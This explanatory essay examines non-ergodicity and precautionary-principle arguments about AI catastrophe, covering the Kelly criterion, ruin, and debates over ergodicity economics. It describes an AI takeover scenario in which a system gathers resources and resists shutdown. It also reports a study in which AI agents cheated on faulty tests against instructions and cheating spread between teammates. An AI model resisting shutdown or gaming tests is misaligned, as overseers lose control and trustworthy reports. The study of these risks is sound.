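# Avoiding irreversible ruin: non-ergodicity arguments about AI catastrophe

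## Why one history can end badly when the average looks good

The non-ergodicity argument about AI is a case for refusing a risk of irreversible catastrophe even when the expected benefits of taking it are very large. The average result over many parallel copies of a gamble can differ from what happens to one player who keeps playing. On this view, humanity is in the position of the one player. If advanced AI might wipe humanity out or leave it permanently unable to recover, then weighing good futures against bad ones by their probabilities gives the wrong answer. Proponents conclude that society should instead stop or slow the technology until its developers can show that it is safe.

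Non-ergodicity arguments criticize ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, which relies on expected value, the sum of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Someone who values a gamble at its expected value, however widely the outcomes spread, is risk-neutral. The case against risk neutrality draws on the mathematics of gambling, an idea from nineteenth-century physics and the theory of ruin in insurance, but it can be explained with a coin toss and some arithmetic.

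### One coin, two averages

Suppose a person with $100 bets on repeated tosses of a fair coin. Heads adds 50% to their current wealth, and tails removes 40% of it. The example comes from Ole Peters, a physicist at the London Mathematical Laboratory and the Santa Fe Institute. He notes in *The infamous coin toss* that some people now call it the Peters coin toss.

After one toss the person has either $150 or $60, which is $105 on average. After two tosses there are four equally likely histories, ending at $225, $90, $90 and $36. Their average is $110.25, another 5% higher, but three of the four histories end below the starting $100. One head and one tail, in either order, multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, and a long run of tosses contains heads and tails in nearly equal proportions. The typical history therefore loses 10% every two tosses, which is a factor of the square root of 0.9, or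 about 0.949, per toss.

The factor of 1.05 describes the ensemble average, or expected value, which is the average outcome over many parallel copies of a gamble at one moment. The factor of 0.949 comes from the time average, which is the average outcome along one history as the player repeats the gamble. After 100 tosses, the two factors lead to very different results. The mean is about $13,150, while the median, which separates the luckier half of players from the unluckier half, is about 52 cents.

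A few extremely lucky histories produce that mean. A player needs at least 56 heads in 100 tosses to finish ahead, and only about 14% of players get them. A player with 71 heads finishes with roughly $117 million. Only about one history in 62,000 has 71 heads or more, but these histories account for more than half of the $13,150. A group of a thousand players would have less than a 2% chance of including even one such winner. Wand, Kamps and Skjold (2024), in *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network*, describe the same pattern, in which nearly everyone ends up with negligible wealth and rare fortunes dominate the average.

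The mean is still correct, and a very large group of players who agreed in advance to pool their winnings would each collect something close to it. The result depends on whether the number of players or the number of tosses goes to infinity first, as Peters (2011) explains in a paper on the history of the problem. With infinitely many players and a fixed number of tosses, the group's average rises by 5% a toss. If the number of players is fixed instead, however large, and the tosses never end, every player's wealth sinks towards zero, and so does the group's average.

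### Ergodic and non-ergodic quantities

The term "ergodic" comes from the physics of gases. The pressure of a gas on the wall of its container is an average over time, but nobody could compute it by following each molecule. In the 1870s, as Peters recounts in *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010), Ludwig Boltzmann and James Clerk Maxwell independently replaced the time average with an ensemble average, which is taken over many imagined copies of the gas. The substitution works for a gas in equilibrium. A quantity is ergodic if its time average equals its ensemble average, and non-ergodic otherwise.

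In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) set a strict test for whether a quantity is ergodic. Its expected value must stay constant over time, and its average along a single history must converge to that value with probability one as the history lengthens. Wealth in the coin game fails this test, but the change in the logarithm of wealth at each toss passes. Each toss adds either 0.405 or −0.511 to the logarithm, however rich the player is, and the average change is −0.053 both across players and along one long history. Exponentiating −0.053 gives the factor of 0.949 per toss.

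A non-ergodic gamble can still be a good one. Suppose heads instead paid a flat $50 and tails cost a flat $40, whatever the player owned. Peters and Gell-Mann point out that wealth would still be non-ergodic, since its expected value would keep rising. But the gain per toss would be ergodic, averaging $5, and a player who could carry debts through a run of losses would come out ahead in the long run. The original coin is ruinous in practice because it multiplies wealth, so each loss shrinks the base on which later gains build.

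### How much to stake

A player can also keep the original coin and hold some money back. Let *f* be the share of wealth that the player exposes to each toss. Heads then multiplies total wealth by 1 + 0.5*f*, and tails multiplies it by 1 − 0.4*f*. The expected logarithm of the growth factor is

g(*f*) = ½ ln(1 + 0.5*f*) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4*f*).

The best share is where the slope of this function is zero, so 0.5/(1 + 0.5*f*) = 0.4/(1 − 0.4*f*), which simplifies to 0.1 = 0.4*f*, or *f* = 0.25. A player who stakes a quarter of current wealth each time multiplies it by 1.125 on heads and 0.9 on tails. The typical growth factor is the square root of 1.0125, a gain of about 0.6% a toss, whereas staking everything on the same coin leads to ruin.

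| Share of wealth staked | Mean after 100 tosses | Median after 100 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $100 |
| One quarter | $346 | $186 |
| One half | $1,181 | $100 |
| Three quarters | $3,970 | $15 |
| All | $13,150 | $0.52 |

In the table, the mean rises with the stake, while the median peaks at a stake of one quarter and falls below the starting $100 once the stake passes one half. The Kelly criterion means staking the share of wealth that gives the highest long-run growth rate. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler who receives baseball results early, over an unreliable wire, and can still bet on the games at even money. If the wire is right 60% of the time, the Kelly stake is 20% of capital. Staking everything would maximise expected capital, which would grow by 20% a bet, but the first wrong tip would leave the gambler broke.

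Kelly used the logarithm because capital after many bets is a product of growth factors. Logarithms turn that product into a sum, and the law of large numbers, by which the average of many independent draws approaches its expected value, applies to sums. He was explicit that the logarithm had nothing to do with how much the gambler values money. He was also explicit that the result assumes a game without end. If play stops after a set number of bets, he conceded, the right stake depends on how the gambler compares a fortune with being broke. And a gambler whose wife allows him one dollar a week, and who cannot reinvest his winnings, should maximise expected value.

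Peters reached the same formula through a much older puzzle, a lottery from 1713 with an infinite expected payout for which few people would pay more than $10. Daniel Bernoulli answered in 1738 that people care about the usefulness of money, and proposed the logarithm to measure it. His answer is an early form of expected utility, the sum of each outcome's value to the chooser multiplied by its probability. In the 2010 paper, Peters derived the logarithm from repeated play with reinvestment, without assuming anything about psychology. His work with Murray Gell-Mann, published in 2016, extended the method to gambles in general, and in 2019 he put the case to a wider audience in *Nature Physics*. The programme, which evaluates gambles by growth over time instead of by expected utility, is now called ergodicity economics. A textbook, *An Introduction to Ergodicity Economics* by Peters and Alexander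 Adamou, came out in June 2025 and, according to the Santa Fe Institute, opens with the same coin. Economists still dispute whether growth over time should guide choice at all.

### The absorbing barrier

A player in Peters's coin game can get close to zero but never reach it, because multiplying by 0.6 always leaves something. Thirteen heads in a row would bring the median player from 52 cents back to $100. Kelly's gambler who stakes everything, by contrast, has nothing left to bet after one loss. Zero is then an absorbing barrier, a state that a process can enter but never leave, such as bankruptcy or extinction. Ruin is a loss of this kind, which ends all later play.

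If each exposure to a danger carries the same probability *p* of ruin, the chance of surviving *n* exposures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, by Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), uses a risk of one in ten thousand as its example. The probability of ruin is then about 10% after 1,000 exposures, 63% after 10,000 and 99% after about 46,000. They conclude that policymakers should treat "any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable". That goes further than the arithmetic, because a risk of one in ten thousand taken once is still one in ten thousand. Ruin approaches certainty only if the exposures continue and the risk in each does not fall too quickly.

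Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader and the lead author of that paper, popularized the point with a casino story in his essay "The Logic of Risk Taking". In the version in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), 100 people go to the casino and gamble. If the 28th goes bust, the 29th is unaffected, and averaging over the whole group gives a good estimate of the casino's edge. But if one person goes every day and goes bust on day 28, that person cannot gamble on day 29. With a 1% chance of ruin per visit, an average of one person in the group of 100 would be ruined, while a person who goes 100 times has a 63% chance of ruin. Taleb recommends judging any repeated risk by how much it shortens life expectancy. He adds that separate risks accumulate, so someone who rides a motorcycle, smokes and joins the mafia cannot assess each risk on its own.

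The casino story resembles the coin example but works differently. In the coin example, the mean and the typical history move in opposite directions. A pure risk of ruin gives the group the same survival rate as each individual. If 10,000 people each face a one-in-ten-thousand risk of ruin 10,000 times, about 3,700 of them survive, and each person's chance of surviving is 37%. Taleb exposes the mistake of applying a figure for a single exposure to a lifetime of exposures. An analyst who calculates expected value over the whole sequence, and counts everything that ruin would cut off, avoids this mistake.

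The two mechanisms can also work together. Suppose a venture adds 5% to the stake each round, except for a one in ten thousand chance that it wipes out the whole stake for good. If a player always stakes everything, mean wealth grows by just under 5% a round forever, yet every history eventually ends at zero. The Kelly criterion rules out this policy because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so no gain, however large, can make up for any chance of losing everything. It recommends staking about 99.8% of wealth each round and holding back the rest, which preserves almost all the growth and ensures that wealth never reaches zero. But this works only if the player can stake part of their wealth, and Kelly listed control over the size of the bet among the essential requirements of his theory.

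### The argument about AI

Extinction would be an absorbing barrier for humanity as a whole. The argument about AI combines this observation with the mathematics of single histories and repeated risks. It also needs claims about AI, and about a world that holds AI back, that coin-toss calculations cannot provide. The full argument is as follows.

1. Advanced AI carries a real chance of ruin for humanity, whether by extinction or by some other loss from which no recovery is possible.
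2. Humanity lives through one history. It cannot pool its losses with parallel copies of itself for which things went well.
3. For a chooser in that position, avoiding ruin comes before maximising expected value. No benefit from AI, however large, justifies an avoidable chance of ruin.
4. The exposure repeats. Each new and more capable system brings a further chance of ruin, and risks that look small one at a time build up towards certainty.
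5. Stopping or slowing the development of AI does not carry a comparable risk of ruin.
6. Therefore society should stop or slow the development of advanced AI until those who want to build it can show that it is safe.

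## Deciding whether advanced AI is a ruin risk

The argument's first premise is that advanced AI carries a real chance of ruin. Many dangerous technologies do not. Cars kill people every day, but each crash is local and traffic resumes. Taleb, Rupert Read, Raphael Douady, Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam wrote their 2014 paper on the precautionary principle to distinguish ruin from ordinary harm, with genetically modified crops as their main example. The paper does not discuss AI, so anyone who cites it against AI has to apply its test to AI separately.

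### The criteria and the cases

Under the precautionary principle, anyone proposing an action suspected of risking severe public harm must show that it is safe. Critics complain that this rule could block almost anything, so Taleb and colleagues restrict it to harm that is irreversible, systemic and fat-tailed. Systemic harm spreads through a connected system instead of staying local. A distribution has fat tails if a single extreme event can dominate the total. Wealth has fat tails because one person can own more than the poorest two billion combined, while body weight has thin tails because nobody weighs as much as ten average adults.

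Risks that spread usually have fat tails. If accidents are independent, good and bad luck largely cancel out and the total stays predictable, but not if one accident causes others. In an interview with the podcaster Tim Ferriss, *Nassim Nicholas Taleb & Scott Patterson* (2023), Taleb said that a drowning in a swimming pool leaves the neighbour's risk unchanged, while a COVID-19 infection raises it. He also suggested, as a rule of thumb, that a risk has thin tails if insurers can cover it.

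The 2014 paper combines exposure and tails in a table with four quadrants:

| | Local exposure | Systemic exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Thin tails | I: safe | II: safe, but with calculated risks |
| Fat tails | III: safe, but with rigorous risk management | IV: the precautionary principle applies |

Taleb and colleagues place genetically modified crops in the fourth quadrant. Modified plants can breed with wild ones, and nobody could then separate them. In 2014 almost 90% of American corn was genetically modified, so a hidden health effect would reach nearly everyone. Traditional breeding is slower, and a harmful variety tends to die out locally before it spreads.

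Small-scale nuclear energy falls outside the principle. A reactor accident can do great damage, but researchers have studied the risks extensively and the harm stays well short of global. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough here, although Taleb and colleagues would apply the principle to large-scale nuclear energy. Vaccination also falls outside the principle because it poses no systemic risk. The criteria leave room for disagreement even among the people who wrote them. The journalist Scott Patterson, who joined Taleb for the interview with Ferriss, said that Read disputes the conclusion about nuclear energy.

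### Uncertainty and the burden of proof

Taleb and colleagues argue that uncertainty about a danger is a reason for more precaution, although people often treat it as a reason to wait for better evidence. Suppose a forecast of how a society will fare has an average of 5, and ruin lies at zero. If the forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the chance of ruin is about 1 in 3.5 million. If the standard deviation is 2, the chance is about 1 in 160, even though the average is the same. Very good outcomes also become more likely, but they cannot help a society that has already been ruined. Someone who distrusts climate models should therefore want more precaution, and the effect matters most where tails are fat.

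This reasoning applies to doubts that widen the range of possible outcomes. Someone who doubts that AI will ever be powerful enough to do great harm is claiming that the range is narrower, and only evidence about AI can show whether that is right.

The burden of proof falls on those who propose an action that could cause ruin, who must show with near-certainty that it is safe. One practical reason, according to Taleb and colleagues, is that evidence of ruin arrives too late to use. Survival so far is also weak evidence of safety, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe.

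They also prefer removing a threat to adding a countermeasure, because interventions in complex systems have side effects, and one meant to prevent ruin may create a new systemic risk. They would rather reduce the activity causing the danger, or build barriers that keep failures local. For AI, this reasoning favours not building a dangerous system over building a second system to police it.

### Is the test too absolute?

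The neurologist Steven Novella reviewed an early version of the paper in *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014). He found the mathematics rigorous but the conclusion too absolute. He said he would accept a hypothetical experiment that could give the world cheap, clean fusion power but had a one-in-a-trillion chance of creating a black hole that swallows the Earth. He also called the paper biologically naive, arguing that ecosystems have many ways of restoring balance and that even invasive species, which he considers far riskier than modified crops, lead to a new equilibrium rather than total collapse.

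The October 2014 version includes replies to the more general charge that the principle would paralyse anyone who took it seriously. One objection is that crossing the road is never totally safe. Taleb and colleagues answer that pedestrians look before they cross, and that one pedestrian's death does not spread to others. Another objection is that nobody has disproved the existence of the Loch Ness monster, so a cautious person must act as if it existed. They answer that a real monster could harm only people at Loch Ness.

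Both replies work because neither danger is systemic. But Novella's black hole would be global and permanent, so it passes the test however improbable it is. Taleb and colleagues accept that some risks are "practically of probability zero" because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years, but a new kind of experiment has no such record. They reserve the principle for a "genuine" risk of ruin without saying how probable a risk must be to count as genuine.

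Novella's objection is biological. He accepts near-zero tolerance for ruin but denies that modified crops could cause it. Probability theory cannot settle that dispute, because whether a technology can cause ruin depends on how it works. Taleb and colleagues reply to appeals to expertise by noting that nobody asks a probabilist who studies roulette whether he is a carpenter, but in roulette the losing outcomes are already known. For AI, finding out whether a ruinous outcome exists means examining each criterion in turn.

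### Could the harm be irreversible?

Extinction is irreversible, so the dispute is over whether AI could cause it or some other loss from which humanity could not recover. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes a decisive route from an accumulative one. On the decisive route, an AI system far more capable than people pursues a goal they did not intend. It gathers resources and resists being switched off because these steps help with almost any goal. Each gain in power makes it harder to stop, and people do not get a second attempt.

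An essay in Noema argues that extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely, because the system would have to overcome many physical limits and researchers would have several "natural checkpoints" at which to reduce the risk. If the checkpoints work, people can still reverse most of the process, and only its final stage counts as ruin. The objection makes a takeover less probable, but a completed takeover would be no easier to reverse.

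On the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions wear down society's ability to recover, until a trigger causes a collapse. Kasirzadeh sets her example in 2040, when fabricated media have ruined public debate, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and household devices have become tools for criminals. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, distrust prevents a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

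Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that harm can spread but weaker evidence that it would be permanent, since economies recovered and the survivors of a worse collapse might rebuild. The accumulative route clearly involves systemic harm, but its irreversibility remains an assumption.

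Gradual damage could still be hard to reverse if nobody noticed it in time. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, develops this point in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. Her paper responds to Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, who start by supposing that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then ask what might prevent it. Their possible answers are technical limits, a ban, AI with harmless goals, and reliable human control. Vredenburgh agrees that this approach shifts the burden of proof onto people who are confident of survival.

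A serious accident might frighten governments into a ban, but Vredenburgh doubts that accumulative damage would cause such an accident in time. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks gradually reduced their cash reserves. A bank that ran short could borrow from others, so the growing weakness caused no failures that might have led to stricter rules. Society's use of AI could make it fragile in the same way. She recommends monitoring like the stress tests central banks now run, which look for weakness before a shock exposes it.

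### Would failures spread?

AI agents, programs that plan and act with little human direction, increasingly work in teams and build on one another's output. Sumer Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether cheating spreads among them. In 17 experiments, he gave 20,111 agents programming problems that included a faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating, against their instructions. In one of the models he tested, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of past work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

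Catching cheats gave limited protection against further cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

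These failures resemble infections more than drownings, because one agent's misconduct makes another's more likely. But warnings from honest agents limited cheating in the networks to 12%, and when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The damage was also trivial, since a programmer could delete the code and start again. Vaid's study is good evidence that AI failures can be systemic, but it provides no evidence that they are irreversible. AI failures have so far been recoverable, though that record proves neither safety nor danger, just as surviving a round of Russian roulette does not prove the game is safe.

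Fat tails are harder to establish because there is no history of AI disasters to estimate a distribution from, so the case has to rest on how people deploy the technology. Taleb and colleagues use the Irish potato famine to show how dependence on a single crop increases the risk of ruin. Copies of one AI model similarly share its weaknesses, so a single flaw could cause failures in many places at once. Vaid's results suggest that using a variety of models would help, since a model that refuses to copy a cheat also stops passing it on.

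### Ruin without superintelligence

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, use non-ergodicity to argue that artificial general intelligence, a machine with the general intelligence of a human being, is impossible. If they are right, a takeover by such a machine is impossible too. They repeat Peters's coin example, but their argument is different. A learning program's good results in training guarantee good results later only if the later data come from the same distribution as the training data. Landgrebe and Smith hold that this condition always fails because human behaviour and its surroundings keep changing, and they attribute the mismatch to non-ergodicity.

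The coin shows that the two ideas are separate. Its odds and payouts never change, so a program could learn them from past tosses without any mismatch. The player's wealth is still non-ergodic. Landgrebe and Smith say that the coin does not generalise to complex systems. Their argument is about what machines can learn, and has no bearing on whether a society with one history should maximise expected value.

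It also does not prove impossibility, because a program may succeed without a guarantee. Landgrebe and Smith attribute high scores on AI tests largely to contaminated training data, with some evidence. OpenAI audited 138 problems from a widely used coding test and found material flaws in 59.4% of them, and several models could reproduce some of the reference solutions. But contamination cannot explain how AI systems in 2026 proved theorems that had been open for decades, because there were no published proofs to memorise. Proof-checking software confirmed many of the results. These proofs refute Landgrebe and Smith's claim that machines cannot cope with novel problems. Their thesis about human intelligence could still hold, because mathematics is more orderly than the social world they have in mind.

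Ruin may not require general intelligence. In *What is to be done?*, a summary of a talk, Rupert Read also considers genuine machine superintelligence very doubtful, but he warns that "Stupid AI" could "quite easily destroy or at least massively diminish humanity". He lists routes including accidental nuclear war, financial meltdown and dangerous synthetic biology, a view close to Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk. If Landgrebe and Smith are right that AI fails when conditions change, relying on it in power grids and markets becomes more dangerous.

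Read's warning is the closest any of the 2014 paper's five authors is known to have come to applying its principle to AI, and he does not mention the principle there. Taleb's widely reported remarks about AI concern the share prices of AI companies. People who use the paper to argue against AI are extending its argument, and cannot claim that its authors jointly endorse the extension.

### How safe is safe enough?

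In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023), Tam Hunt, a lawyer and philosopher, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, put the burden of proof on AI companies. They argue that controlling a superintelligent system would require people to explain its choices, predict them and verify the predictions, and that people cannot do this for something far more intelligent than themselves. With so much at stake, they consider merely probabilistic confidence unacceptable. They compare building such a system to Russian roulette "with a live round in almost every chamber" and call for a pause.

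If control is impossible in principle, no developer could ever meet this burden, and a pause until someone proves safety would never end. Yampolskiy now accepts that conclusion, and in a 2026 interview on The Great Simplification he said that a pause is not enough and called for a permanent ban. But if catastrophe is almost certain, an ordinary expected-value calculation is enough to reject advanced AI for almost any plausible benefit, without a special rule about ruin. The precautionary principle therefore matters most to people who think the chance of catastrophe is small.

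Huw Price's *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) addresses that case. Price, a philosopher and former director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was responding to a *Nature* editorial that urged readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Criminal courts place the heavier burden of proof on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is such a serious mistake. For AI, Price argues, wrongly dismissing a catastrophe is the worse mistake, so the heavier burden falls on those who would dismiss the risk.

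One can accept a version of this argument without putting extinction at the centre of policy. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan argue that extreme risks should not dominate the debate about AI, but they support applying the precautionary principle.

Price also suggests the airline accident rate as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. Airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. This bound is generous, since a one-in-ten-million chance of killing eight billion people still amounts to 800 expected deaths. No developer could demonstrate a risk that low for a new technology with no accident record, so whoever carries the burden of proof is likely to lose the argument.

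The comparison with aviation also leaves open what counts as one flight. It might be the release of one AI model, a year of development, or the whole effort to build advanced AI. Vredenburgh shows that this choice can change whether the principle calls for caution. If the principle applies only above some threshold of risk, each new system may fall below it, and given the benefits a decision-maker will probably have to go ahead. But the combined risk of the same decisions may exceed the threshold. The principle doesn't specify which scope is correct, and Vredenburgh expects politicians to choose the narrow one. Taleb and colleagues avoid the problem by setting no threshold, so that any genuine risk of ruin is enough to stop a single project, but they must then also forbid Novella's fusion experiment.

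## Choosing a decision rule when ruin is possible

Suppose that advanced AI does carry a risk of ruin. The argument's third premise is that avoiding ruin comes before maximising expected value, so no benefit can justify an avoidable chance of ruin. That premise needs a decision rule to support it, and we can compare the candidates using a simple game in which each round has a 90% chance of doubling the value of the world and a 10% chance of ending it. The economist Tyler Cowen put a similar gamble to the philosopher William MacAskill, who argues for giving great weight to future generations.

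If the world starts with a value of 1, its expected value after one round is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8, and each further round multiplies it by 1.8. Between rounds 10 and 50, the expected value rises from 357 to about 5.8 trillion, while the chance of survival falls from 35% to 0.5%. In one simulation of 500 such worlds, the last one ended in round 59, about when the expected number of survivors falls to one.

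### Does expected value misdescribe the game?

Each round of the gamble looks attractive on its own, but repeated play makes destruction almost certain. Some advocates of ergodicity economics conclude that even someone who judges actions only by their consequences should refuse a long series of rounds.

The expected value of 5.8 trillion already includes the destruction. It combines a 0.5% chance of a world worth more than a quadrillion with a 99.5% chance of nothing. A risk-neutral chooser can know these odds and still play without making an error of calculation. Most people would find that choice appalling, which is a good reason to reject risk neutrality.

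Whether the game counts as repeated also depends on how one describes it. Two rounds amount to a single gamble with an 81% chance of quadrupling the world's value and a 19% chance of ending it. Someone who cares only about the final result should judge both descriptions alike. Using expected value for one-off gambles and another rule for repeated ones can therefore give different answers for the same gamble.

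### Diminishing returns

Expected utility theory offers a more familiar reason to refuse such a gamble. Someone may think that doubling the world's value would make things less than twice as good. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, stress that this theory needs no assumption about ergodicity. It applies even if the choice happens only once and nobody receives the average outcome.

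Suppose a world of value *x* has utility *x*/(1 + *x*), which approaches 1 as *x* grows. The present world has utility 0.5 and a dead one has utility 0. Playing one round raises expected utility to 0.6, and a second raises it to 0.648. A third leaves it unchanged and every later round lowers it, so someone maximizing expected utility would stop after two or three rounds.

| Rounds played | Chance of survival | Expected value | Expected square root of value | Expected *x*/(1 + *x*) | Expected logarithm |
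|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 90% | 1.8 | 1.27 | 0.6 | −∞ |
| 2 | 81% | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0.648 | −∞ |
| 10 | 35% | 357 | 11.2 | 0.348 | −∞ |
| 50 | 0.5% | 5.8 trillion | 173,000 | 0.005 | −∞ |

Critics of ergodicity economics often reply that ordinary risk aversion already rules out gambles like this. The table shows that whether it does depends on how steeply returns diminish. A chooser whose utility is the square root of value would refuse the game if the chance of doubling were 51%, but would keep playing forever if it were 90%. At 90%, a chooser whose utility is a power of value would refuse the first round only if the exponent were below about 0.15.

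Expected utility theory can therefore recommend great caution about ruin, but only if the chooser puts that caution into the utility function. Many utilitarians are reluctant to do this, because diminishing returns to the world's value seem to imply that saving a life matters less when many other people are already doing well. Peters's approach is appealing partly because it is meant to justify caution without assuming diminishing returns.

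### Maximising growth over time

Peters and Gell-Mann propose that people should maximise time-average growth, and hold that maximising the expected value of a non-ergodic quantity "cannot be considered rational for an individual". They look for a transformation of wealth whose changes are ergodic. This is wealth itself if gains and losses add, which makes the rule risk-neutral, and the logarithm of wealth if they multiply. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Alexander Adamou, 2018) extends the method to other kinds of change and identifies the transformation with the utility function of standard theory. On this account, the shape of that function comes from a person's circumstances, not their temperament.

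In the 90/10 game, a doubling adds 0.693 to the logarithm of the world's value. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the average change is also minus infinity, and the rule forbids playing. It would do so even if the chance of ruin were one in a trillion. Worse, the rule cannot rank two options that both risk ruin. A version of the game with a 0.1% chance of ruin is obviously better than the original, but both score minus infinity. If refusing to play also leaves some chance of ruin, perhaps from an asteroid, then refusing gets the same score. Kelly's gambler can avoid this problem by holding some money back, but humanity cannot hold part of itself back from a risk of extinction.

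The result also depends on the loss being exactly total. If a disaster left 1/512 of the world's value, nine doublings would make up for it. The game produces nine doublings per disaster on average, so long-run growth would be zero. If any more than 1/512 remains, the rule recommends playing. With a 0.1% chance of disaster, it recommends playing even if the disaster leaves only one part in 10³⁰⁰. The rule accepts that loss even though no one could tell the remnant from extinction, which the rule treats as infinitely bad.

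### The dispute over the growth rule

Doctor and colleagues use a similarly extreme case to argue against the growth rule. A person with $10,000 must choose between two processes, each lasting three rounds. The first is certain to divide wealth by 1,000 every round, which leaves a tiny fraction of a cent. The second multiplies wealth by ten each round, except for a one-in-10,000 chance of dividing it by 10²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. The person then has a better than 99.9% chance of ending with $10 million. The growth rule favours the first process because the rare loss is so large that it outweighs the likely gains in the average logarithm of wealth.

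A rule for one history has to work for short histories as well as long ones. It is therefore not enough to reply that this rule is meant for long sequences, even though the second process would indeed destroy the player's wealth over enough rounds. Applied to population, the first process would reduce eight billion people to eight. Someone worried about ruin should hardly prefer that to about a one in 3,300 chance of extinction.

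The economist Paul Samuelson made a more basic objection decades before Peters. In the long run, a player who maximises growth will almost certainly finish ahead of one who stakes a different fixed share of wealth. In 1974 Samuelson and Robert Merton wrote that this fact had "tempted various writers" to treat growth as the criterion of rational choice, and they rejected the inference. The probability of finishing ahead does not measure the size of the lead. In the coin game, staking half of one's wealth instead of a quarter lowers the median but more than triples the mean, so it is not a mistake for a player who cares about the mean.

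Samuelson also showed that always choosing the option more likely to finish ahead can produce circular preferences. Suppose a draw has three equally likely outcomes. Option A pays $3, $1 or $2, option B pays $2, $3 or $1, and option C pays $1, $2 or $3. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in two of the three outcomes. The growth rule avoids such circles because it gives each gamble a score, but its advocates cannot justify it simply by saying that it usually wins.

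*'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (Toda, 2023) compares the two theories on a standard problem, dividing money between shares and a safe asset. The growth rule puts a fraction (μ − *r*)/σ² into shares, where μ is their expected return, σ their volatility and *r* the safe return. Expected utility, in its most common form, divides that fraction by γ, a measure of the investor's aversion to risk. The two agree when γ is 1 (logarithmic utility). If shares return 7% with a volatility of 20% and the safe asset returns 2%, every investor following the growth rule would borrow to hold 125% of their wealth in shares. Under expected utility, an investor with a γ of 3 would hold about 42%.

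Toda mainly objects that ergodicity economics has no answer to a slightly more complex problem, in which a person earns, spends and invests over three periods of life. He calls the approach pseudoscience because it makes so few testable predictions. That label is too strong, since his own portfolio formula is a testable prediction. But the lack of an answer to the three-period problem matters for decisions about humanity, because people care about how they live along the way as well as how fast the total grows.

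*The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Ford and Kay, 2023) argues that ergodicity economics is the old growth rule with a new metaphysical justification, and that no general theory of choice under uncertainty can leave out psychology. Eleven defenders, including Peters, answered in the same journal, Econ Journal Watch. Their *Reply to "The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty"* (Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues, 2023) says that Ford and Kay wrongly assume the theory works only where no measurable uncertainty remains. Each option does have one certain growth rate over an endless sequence, but Hulme and colleagues say that uncertainty is large in the conditions where they apply the model. They add that experiments can distinguish the two theories. *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics* (Ford and Kay, 2024)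 replies that the original criticism "remains unanswered".

The two sides also disagree about whether the rule satisfies the axioms of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. Ford and Kay say that growth-optimal approaches are always incompatible with expected utility theory. Berman and Kirstein (2021), in *Risk Preferences in Time Lotteries*, say that growth-optimality satisfies the standard axioms. The essay *On The Independence Axiom* takes a third view, that the rule violates the independence axiom and that this makes it better. The axiom requires that a preference between two gambles stay the same when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. When the way wealth changes is fixed, the growth rule uses one utility function and can satisfy the axiom. If the third gamble changes how wealth grows, the utility function changes too, and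 the preference may reverse.

For ruin, the continuity axiom matters more. It requires that if someone prefers a great outcome to a good one, and a good one to a terrible one, then some chance of the terrible outcome is small enough to accept for a chance at the great one. People accept such trades with their own lives when they drive across town for a better dinner. Giving extinction a score of minus infinity rules out the trade however small the chance of extinction. One can reject continuity when humanity is at stake, but that is a moral position, which the mathematics of time averages does not establish.

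### What people choose

Defenders of the growth rule point to evidence that people follow it. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (Meder, Rabe and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment that tested 18 people in Denmark on two days. Each participant started each day with 1,000 kroner, about $155, and learned how a set of images changed their wealth. On one day the images added or subtracted up to 428 kroner, and on the other they multiplied wealth by factors from about one half to about two. Participants then made 312 choices a day between two gambles, each of which had two equally likely images as outcomes. At the end of each day, the researchers applied ten randomly chosen results to the participant's money.

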